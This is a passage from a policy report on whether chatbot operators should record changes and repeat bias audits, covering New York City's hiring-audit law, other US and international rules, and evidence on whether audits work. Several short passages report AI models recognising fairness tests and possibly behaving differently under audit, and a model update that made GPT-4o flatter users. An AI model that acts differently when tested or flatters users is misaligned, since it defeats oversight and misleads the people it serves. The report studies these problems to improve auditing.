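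### How many employers complied

The best early evidence on compliance comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues. They had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then asked employers to correct any errors. *New Research*, an article by Consumer Reports, which took part in the study, reports that 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the law. Among those 267, the students found 14 audits (5%) and 12 notices (4%).

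These figures do not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not substantially assist anyone. A few may have posted audits that the students missed, since some of the audits they found were in website footers, drop-down menus or downloadable files. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them and do not have to publish that decision.

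The audits that employers did post may also make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Most of the audited tools passed the four-fifths rule, while other research suggested that many hiring tools fail it. Wright and colleagues suspect that employers held back unfavourable results. A bad audit could help a rejected applicant sue, so a lawyer might advise a client that breaking Local Law 144 is the smaller risk. DLA Piper puts the maximum fine at $1,500 per violation per day. Confidential reporting to a regulator would reduce the fear of lawsuits, but applicants would lose the information the law was meant to give them.

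The researchers proposed covering tools based on what they do, such as ranking applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the result. They also wanted employers to file audits in one central database, which would make missing audits easier to spot and let investigators compare results for the same tool across employers.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". The city relied mainly on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools were misrouted and never reached the department.

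The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. One company can have several of these problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and the Comptroller thought these failures probably extended beyond the 32 reviews.

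The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask for demonstrations of the tools. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, because it had a new commissioner, more money and more staff. Repeating the student survey would show whether more employers now publish audits.

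New York's experience casts doubt on whether requiring audits by law will produce them. It is weaker evidence against the value of audits, because so few appeared and the city barely checked them.

### Other US rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this size or a substantially modified version of an old one. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. These rules address catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills more than 50 people, so a company can comply without testing for bias.

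New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and broadly follows the California law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Neither law would require a report on a chatbot that suggested lower salaries to women.

California's employment regulations are more relevant to bias. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The rules do not require a bias audit, but if an applicant sues for discrimination, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the tests were, and how it responded to the results. An employer with a two-year-old audit of a retired model would therefore have a weaker defence than one that had tested its current model last month. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports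 of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules facing the state's employers as increasingly complex.

Colorado came closer than any other US state to requiring repeated checks. Its 2024 AI law required deployers of high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, and to review them yearly for discrimination. Businesses objected to the burden, and the state postponed the law from February to June 2026. Colorado then replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, so its combination of scheduled and triggered checks was never tested in practice. The new law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is narrower. It mainly covers notices, explanations, human review and record-keeping, and drops the yearly impact assessments.

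Federal procurement rules use "bias" in a different sense. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A December 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office turned these "Unbiased AI Principles" into contract terms. Vendors must provide documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask about the system prompt, filters and bias test results.

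The government can end the contract if the vendor violates the principles and does not fix the violation. But the memorandum sets no standard test for neutrality and no timetable for repeating one, and it covers only what federal agencies buy. A separate budget office memorandum from April 2025 requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use and monitor it afterwards for harmful effects. High-impact AI could include a chatbot that helps decide who receives benefits.

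### Standards that companies can adopt

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI. The organisation should plan changes, keep technical documents and event logs, monitor its systems, and assess their effects on people, both at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. Certification bodies normally visit every year and renew the certificate every three years. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

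This standard covers all three practices in some form and can apply to an ordinary chatbot. Its weakness is that it certifies how the organisation is managed, not how the chatbot behaves. A company chooses its own measures and limits, so it could follow its procedures and still run a biased chatbot. A customer who sees the certificate should check which products it covers and ask for the latest test results.

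IEEE 7003-2024, a voluntary standard from an engineers' association, deals with bias directly. Developers keep a "bias profile", a running record of who the system could affect, which groups the data represent, the risks, and how the developers dealt with them. They revisit the profile as the data or the setting changes. This would suit the recruitment firm's chatbot, because a new group of applicants can matter as much as a new model. The standard does not set a universal limit on bias.

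The AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary. It recommends that organisations evaluate fairness, document the results, monitor systems in use and plan for changes and incidents. Neither the framework nor NIST's later report on monitoring specifies how often to do this.

### The UK's advice on blocking releases

The UK government's *AI Insights* advises organisations to test for bias automatically before every release and to block any version that exceeds a limit, even if it is better in other ways. Such a limit can catch only faults that someone has thought to measure, so it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users.

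After release, the organisation should analyse a sample of live conversations and raise an alert when a measure stays outside its normal range. For critical applications, software should automatically restore the last version known to be fair, which is possible only while that version is still available. After Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash, a deployer could not have returned to it through the same service and would have needed a tested substitute from elsewhere or a way to work without the chatbot.

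The guidance matches the work to the risk:

| Risk level | Examples of recommended checks |
|---|---|
| Low | A bias check before launch, then attention to user feedback |
| Medium | BBQ questions and automated tests every month |
| High | Tests on combinations of groups, continuous monitoring and a compliance audit |
| Critical | A bias assessment for each release and an external audit every month |

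Even internal tools get a bias check, so that check is the closest thing to a baseline for every system. But the upper levels may cover too much. A public customer service chatbot starts at high risk, and open-ended answers raise the level by one step. Read literally, this puts almost every public chatbot in the critical group, including one that gives a shop's opening hours. The guidance is voluntary, and many organisations might ignore it if it recommended a monthly external audit for such a chatbot.

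### Pre-approved changes to medical AI

Regulators faced a similar problem with AI in medical devices, since companies want to improve the software after approval. In the US, a company normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve planned changes in advance as part of a "predetermined change control plan".

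FDA guidance from December 2024 describes a three-part plan for model changes. The company first lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the scores the new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the risks and benefits of the changes, separately and in combination. The plan allows the company to release a new version without another application only if the change is in the plan and the version passes the tests.

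A recruitment firm could write a similar plan for switching to the next version of Claude. It might run both versions on the same 2,000 invented applications and switch only if it could rule out a gap of more than two points between women and men. The EU AI Act allows for such plans, because changes planned in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

The approach would suit a deployer with one well-defined task better than it would suit ChatGPT as a whole. The FDA expects changes to be specific and to fit the device's intended use, whereas one update to a general chatbot can affect how it writes essays, answers medical questions and gives voting advice. Nobody could set pass marks for every use. Advance approval would also require a regulator with enough staff to read the plans, and a fault in the approved tests would carry over to every later update.

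### Model risk management in banks

Banks have long used models to set prices and predict who will repay a loan. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another US bank regulator issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risks of using models. They asked banks to keep an inventory of their models and have people independent of the developers check each one. They also asked banks to monitor each model, compare its predictions with actual outcomes, review it at least once a year, and check it again after any material change.

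The advice on purchased models fits companies that deploy chatbots especially well. A bank remained responsible for a model even if the seller kept its workings secret. The bank was supposed to ask the seller for test results, run its own tests on its own customers, and prepare for the seller to withdraw the product. A recruitment firm that uses Claude could do all of this without seeing the weights. It would not need permission for each update, which the FDA's system requires.

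The comparison with banks has limits. A bank eventually learns whether borrowers repaid their loans, while a recruiter rarely gets such clear feedback. SR 11-7 dealt with inaccurate or misused models and left discrimination mainly to fair lending law, so a chatbot operator would have to add a bias test to the bank's routine.

In April 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance to banks on model risk, with more flexible guidance that excludes generative AI because the technology is changing so quickly. Banks can still apply SR 11-7's procedures to their chatbots, and they still have general duties to manage risk and avoid discrimination. But SR 11-7 covered the problem of relying on another company's changing model better than other rules did, and banks no longer have that direct guidance for chatbots.

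### Coverage in December 2026

The table lists what each law or standard requires or recommends. An "ordinary chatbot" is one that answers general questions and has no role in decisions about jobs, credit or medical care.

| Instrument | Status | Recording changes | Monitoring in use | Repeated bias audits | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes | No fixed interval; new assessment after a substantial modification | Not covered |
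| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, in force | Yes, for the model | Mainly serious incidents, for the most powerful models | No | Model covered, product layer not |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Law, in force | No | No | Yearly | Not covered |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | New and substantially modified large models | Serious safety incidents | No | Only if its model is large enough |
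| New York RAISE Act | Law, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Serious safety incidents | No | Only if its model is large enough |
| California employment rules | Law, in force | Decision data kept for four years | No | No, but recent tests can help a defence | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Law, from January 2027 | Some records | No | No | Not covered |
| US "unbiased AI" rules | Contract terms for federal purchases | Some documents | User reports | No fixed interval | Only if an agency buys it |
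| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, certifiable | Yes | Yes | Impact assessments, at intervals the company sets | If the operator opts in |
| IEEE 7003 | Voluntary | Yes, for bias | Yes | Yes, with no fixed interval | If the operator opts in |
| NIST risk framework | Guidance | Yes | Yes | Yes, with no fixed interval | Yes |
| UK *AI Insights* | Guidance | Full trail at critical risk | Yes | Monthly tests from medium risk upwards | Yes |
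| FDA change plans | Optional route under binding device law | Yes | As the plan sets out | Tests for each planned change | Not covered |
| US bank model guidance | Guidance, revised in April 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Not covered |

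## Should both practices be a minimum for every deployed system?

The argument for making every chatbot operator record its changes and keep checking the running system for bias has five premises:

1. Changes after release affect people.
2. The people affected usually cannot see the changes.
3. Records and repeated audits would reveal the harmful changes.
4. Operators correct harmful changes once others can see them.
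5. A common minimum achieves this better than competition, lawsuits or voluntary promises.

It is fairly easy to show that chatbots change and that outsiders cannot see how, but harder to show that audits find the right faults, that companies act on the results, and that a rule for every deployed system is worth the burden.

### Hidden changes and their effects

Some changes that affect bias look harmless. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), researchers asked models whether to interview job candidates. When they added a description of the employer, Meta, to the prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o all developed a racial bias of 6% to 9%. A recruitment firm could easily make the same edit to give its chatbot some background, without thinking about fairness.

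A sceptic could reply that such studies use invented applicants. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), an audit of recruitment models, warns that a model's responses to altered CVs do not show what happens to real applicants. Model changes can also reduce bias. In the hiring tests by Gao, Jiang and Yan, OpenAI's models first favoured White applicants, then slightly favoured Black ones, and then, with GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear gap. An employer who switched to each new model without checking for bias would have ended up with a fairer tool.

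That employer would have been lucky, though, and perhaps not for every group. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models favoured female and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Inside the models, post-training had shifted the effect of disability towards lower odds of being hired, and the effects of gender and race towards higher odds. The argument holds even if only some changes do harm, because an operator cannot tell which ones without checking.

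The people affected are in a worse position to check. Their complaints are not enough, because a rejected applicant sees one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery and the decline of Claude Code, but both faults were visible in a single session. Even professional researchers can be caught out. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice.

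### What records and audits would find

An audit measures an effect but not its cause. Facchini found a shift in GPT-4.1 but could not say why it had happened, because the answers from 2025 are not labeled with the model that produced them. A change record lists what an operator changed, though often not what the change did. With both, someone who finds a new gap between groups has a short list of changes that may have caused it.

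This depends on the chatbot behaving normally during the audit. Vohra and Ravikiran give some reason for concern, since the models they tested described most requests to compare near-identical candidates as fairness or bias tests. But the share fell to 2% when the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and to zero when they sent applications one at a time. A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently. The models were just as likely to describe a request as a fairness or bias test when the candidates differed only in irrelevant details.

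An auditor can therefore avoid much of the problem by sending single applications in the product's usual format and comparing the answers afterwards. Newer models may detect subtler clues, so auditors would need to keep measuring how often models recognise the tests. These steps don't stop an operator from deliberately giving testers special treatment, and inside access is the better defence against that.

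A more ordinary danger is that an unrealistic test will miss bias. In the study that added Meta's description, four open models showed less than 2% bias with a simple prompt, and instructions not to discriminate seemed to work. With realistic prompts, differences in interview rates reached 15% for some combinations of model and instruction. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a summary of hiring experiments by Tambe and colleagues, concludes that an audit has to match how the model is used.

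Facchini adds that a company can meet a fixed target while the bias moves elsewhere, as it did between DeepSeek's two models. A minimum standard that prescribed one benchmark for everyone would miss faults like these. A better standard would require operators to test the decisions their own product makes.

Another worry is that nobody will read the change records. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* describes a typical audit as ending with a report that is filed away or released to satisfy the law. Change records are longer and duller than audit reports, so they could easily be treated the same way.

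People need to read a change record only occasionally, such as when an applicant challenges a rejection from last March and an investigator needs to know which model and prompt produced it. Software can also read the record and start a bias test whenever the model's name changes. Both uses require dates and fixed fields, so loosely written notes would not be enough.

### Whether companies correct what audits reveal

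The best evidence on this point is old and concerns face analysis, not chatbots. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that classify people in photographs as male or female. Their study, *Gender Shades*, found much higher error rates for some groups than for others, with the highest for darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the same products again in August 2018, along with two others. The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups each product served worst and best.

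| Product | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the original audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and results did not get worse for any group. Raji and Buolamwini think it mattered that the audit named several competitors at once, because a company that did nothing would have looked worse than its rivals.

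The study can't prove that the audit caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But the study does show why an independent retest is useful. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its update, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident.

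The correction was also narrow. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon's and Microsoft's systems had their smallest gaps in classifying gender, a task on which outsiders had publicly audited both companies. The paper suggests that audits may push companies to fix only what auditors test. In 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones.

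Later cases are mixed. Twitter's photo-cropping software tended to keep White faces in the picture. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, Twitter stopped using it for most previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed the bias.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, collected 341 academic papers on audits from 2018 to 2022 and also examined audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some audits led to change, and academic ones often achieved less than the others. Journalists had the most effect. Their investigations helped to end the use of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities, and led to a settlement in which the US Department of Justice made Facebook stop using an advertising tool for housing. Among campaigners, the American Civil Liberties Union won a court order against welfare cuts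 that an algorithm had calculated for disabled people in Idaho.

The comparison is a little unfair to academics. Birhane and colleagues' sample leans towards journalism that succeeded, because they chose ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent outlets in this field. Still, in most of the successful cases, the audit publicly named a product, and a court, a regulator or angry customers could hurt the company behind it.

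There is less evidence about chatbots. Disclosure clearly led to a correction when xAI withdrew Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump after users found it in the visible system prompt. Metaxa and Engler also believe that many companies now announce changes to their models partly because researchers found drift in ChatGPT. The shift in hiring bias between GPT-3.5 Turbo and later models may have had nothing to do with audits, so it is not proof of their effect. Testing several named chatbots before and after a public bias audit, as Raji and Buolamwini did for face analysis, would be far more convincing.

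On this evidence, much of an audit's effect comes from publicity and the threat of consequences. A minimum standard that let every operator keep its results confidential would lose most of what made Gender Shades effective.

### Audits as a shield

Some researchers think audits can do harm. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, discusses "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It argues that a loose auditing standard can add to the problem by lending credibility to poor audits. If so, a compulsory minimum could leave people worse off, because a company with a biased chatbot could show its critics a certificate from a weak audit.

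For example, HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined the scope itself. Critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings. Birhane and colleagues point out that the company announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, only after a privacy group filed a formal complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission.

Hartmann and colleagues, who developed a cheaper way to audit language models, warn that companies might test only the measures on which they do well. A post in ICLR Blogposts goes further and calls fairness audits "legitimation theater", because managers and regulators can point to a finished audit as a reason not to look again. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) repeats a related criticism, that outsiders scrutinize the audited firm but the firm keeps the power to act. The audit was possible only because the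 social network X had chosen to publish some of its code.

Compulsory audits have these problems too. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examined the audit reports and found that auditors' approaches and results varied widely, and that auditors lacked methods that could assess complex algorithms.

A well-designed rule can make it harder for companies to use a passed audit as a shield. It can require operators to state the largest acceptable gap before the test and to publish the counts for each group, including failures. Change records also help, because they show when the company has replaced the model that passed. Even ICLR Blogposts does not propose abolishing audits. It suggests limits beyond which a company could not deploy a system without written justification, along with repeated audits,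 perhaps every quarter, and a right for affected people to challenge decisions.

The complaint about power is harder to answer. If an audit finds that a chatbot rejects too many women and nobody can make the operator change it, repeating the audit will only further document the harm. A rule that requires audits therefore also needs to require a response, such as fixing the fault or publicly explaining why the operator will not, by a set deadline.

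### Competition, lawsuits and promises

Even if audits work, the law may not need to require them, because buyers might choose fairer products anyway. Gender Shades suggests that competition can be powerful, but only after someone has published comparable results. Competition also works badly when the buyer is not the person at risk. For example, an employer chooses the hiring tool, and a rejected applicant cannot switch to a different one.

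Lawsuits give applicants more power. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its hiring software discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Gao, Jiang and Yan call the case the first of its kind and report that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use the software. A large award could persuade every vendor to test its products.

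But an applicant has to suspect discrimination before suing, and by the time the case reaches court, the provider may have retired the model. A change record would at least identify which model was used. Researchers also suspect that fear of lawsuits led some New York employers to keep unfavourable audits to themselves. A legal duty would require operators to test, although they could still write their records as vaguely as possible.

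Voluntary commitments have a mixed record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the US government. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The scores reflect only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and just one of the eight commitments was about publishing. Some companies may therefore have kept commitments without publishing evidence, and nobody had set up a way to check.

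Researchers who examined the websites of Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek reached a similar view, concluding that governments would have to require or reward responsible behaviour. None of the sites identified who was accountable for harm caused by the company's chatbot, according to George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality*. However, a company's website is weak evidence of what the company does. The notice periods that Facchini checked are better evidence because they can be compared with specific promises. OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had stated.

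The best argument against a compulsory minimum is that New York City tried something like it and few employers published audits, partly because they could decide for themselves whether the law covered them. A rule for every operator would remove that choice. But it would also give regulators far more companies to supervise, and New York's regulators struggled to check the audits of 32 companies.

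### Secrets, attackers, small firms and urgent fixes

AI companies resist outside access because it could expose trade secrets and private data, as Goyal and colleagues explain. A very detailed change record could also expose how a company trains its models. But an entry can be useful with much less detail. OpenAI's second account of the GPT-4o update was informative without disclosing the company's training data or code.

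Bias auditors can also work without most of a company's secrets. Goyal and colleagues found that auditors can partly substitute one resource for another, so a company that refuses to open up its model could allow more queries instead. This would not help much if the company falsifies its answers.

The security objection is more serious. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary API access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities or get around its safeguards. A public record that gave the wording of a new safety filter, or described a weakness the company had not yet fixed, would help attackers.

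The standard practice in computer security is to tell the company about a flaw first and the public later. Gender Shades did this for bias. Each company received its results on 19 December 2017, without the other companies being identified, and the named results became public on 9 February 2018. An operator could likewise give a regulator the full entry at once and publish the sensitive part after a fixed delay. Someone outside the operator would have to check what it held back, because it could otherwise cite security to hide anything embarrassing.

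Cost has been the most politically successful objection. Colorado dropped its yearly impact assessments after businesses complained about the burden. Metaxa and Engler favour constant monitoring by outsiders but call it "costly and complex". For a small deployer, an automatic log and a basic change detector cost very little. The main expense is staff time for designing a bias test and interpreting the result, and a café whose chatbot gives its opening hours would get almost nothing for that expense.

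Operators could also object that paperwork would delay urgent fixes. In March 2023, the chief executive of X said the company updated its algorithm "every 24 to 48 hours". A chatbot that changed that often would need between 180 and 365 audits a year if each change had to be audited first. A slow audit could also keep a harmful version in use. For example, when OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt late in the evening to reduce flattery, waiting a week for test results would have been unreasonable.

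A minimum standard can avoid this by requiring operators to record a change immediately and audit it afterwards, but a biased version may then run for some days before anyone finds out. That is tolerable for a chatbot that recommends films. If the chatbot rejects job applicants, the operator should test planned changes before release and postpone the audit only in emergencies.

### Three ways to assign the duties

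A law could give every provider and deployer the same duties to record, monitor and audit. It could instead require everyone to keep a record, but require only operators with many users or influence over important decisions to monitor and audit. Or it could place all the duties on providers, who would pass their records to deployers.

To compare the costs, suppose that 1,000 deployers build products on one model, and that 50 of them use it for important decisions or have very large audiences. Suppose also that the provider replaces the model three times in a year, and that every party required to audit does so after each replacement.

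| | Same duties for all | Scaled duties | Providers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update | Recorded, with the testers' doubts; a bias audit would miss the flattery | Same | Same |
| Google's redirect of gemini-3.7-flash, in a hiring tool | Recorded, and tested in the tool | Same | Recorded, but tested only by Google |
| A description of the employer added to a hiring prompt | Recorded and tested | Same | Missed |
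| A shop's chatbot gives worse answers in Spanish after a prompt edit | Recorded and tested | Recorded, but probably not tested | Missed |
| Audits in a year | 3,003 | 153 | 3 |

Placing the duties on providers is by far the cheapest option. Facchini objects that most proposals for continuous auditing give the job to the deployer, who neither changes the model nor sees when it changes, and this is a good argument for making providers responsible. But a provider cannot test a prompt it did not write against applicants it knows nothing about. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots against the harms listed in a Canadian bill and treated the API and the consumer product as separate systems. By the same reasoning, a deployer's product needs its own test.

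Deployers would also have to trust the records they received. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* lists cases in which technology companies delayed promised data, did not provide it, or supplied data with errors that undermined published research. A deployer with its own saved test questions could at least notice when a provider's account did not match the model's behaviour.

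Equal duties for all would in theory catch the most faults, but 950 of the 1,000 deployers would be auditing products that pose little risk. Many would probably buy the cheapest certificate, which is what critics of audit-washing fear. Scaled duties avoid most of that waste. They would miss some smaller faults, such as the shop's poor Spanish, and some companies would argue that their product belonged in the lower group. Regulators can limit these arguments by sorting products by what they do, as researchers proposed for New York's hiring law.

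Scaling the duties does not settle who should carry them out. Facchini would make the provider responsible for the model and its name, and the deployer responsible for relying on an audit result that describes the model on one date. The provider would give notice of changes and state in every response which model produced it. The deployer would keep its own prompts and test questions, and repeat the test when the model changed. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* likewise advises employers to audit with their own applicants' data, and again after model updates. Providers do not promise notice of model changes in their standard contracts, so deployers would need new contract terms or a law requiring it.

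The café would not have to do much of this itself. It probably bought its chatbot from a software company that serves hundreds of similar businesses with almost the same prompt. That company could keep one change record for all of them and, if they had enough users in total, run one bias audit for them too.
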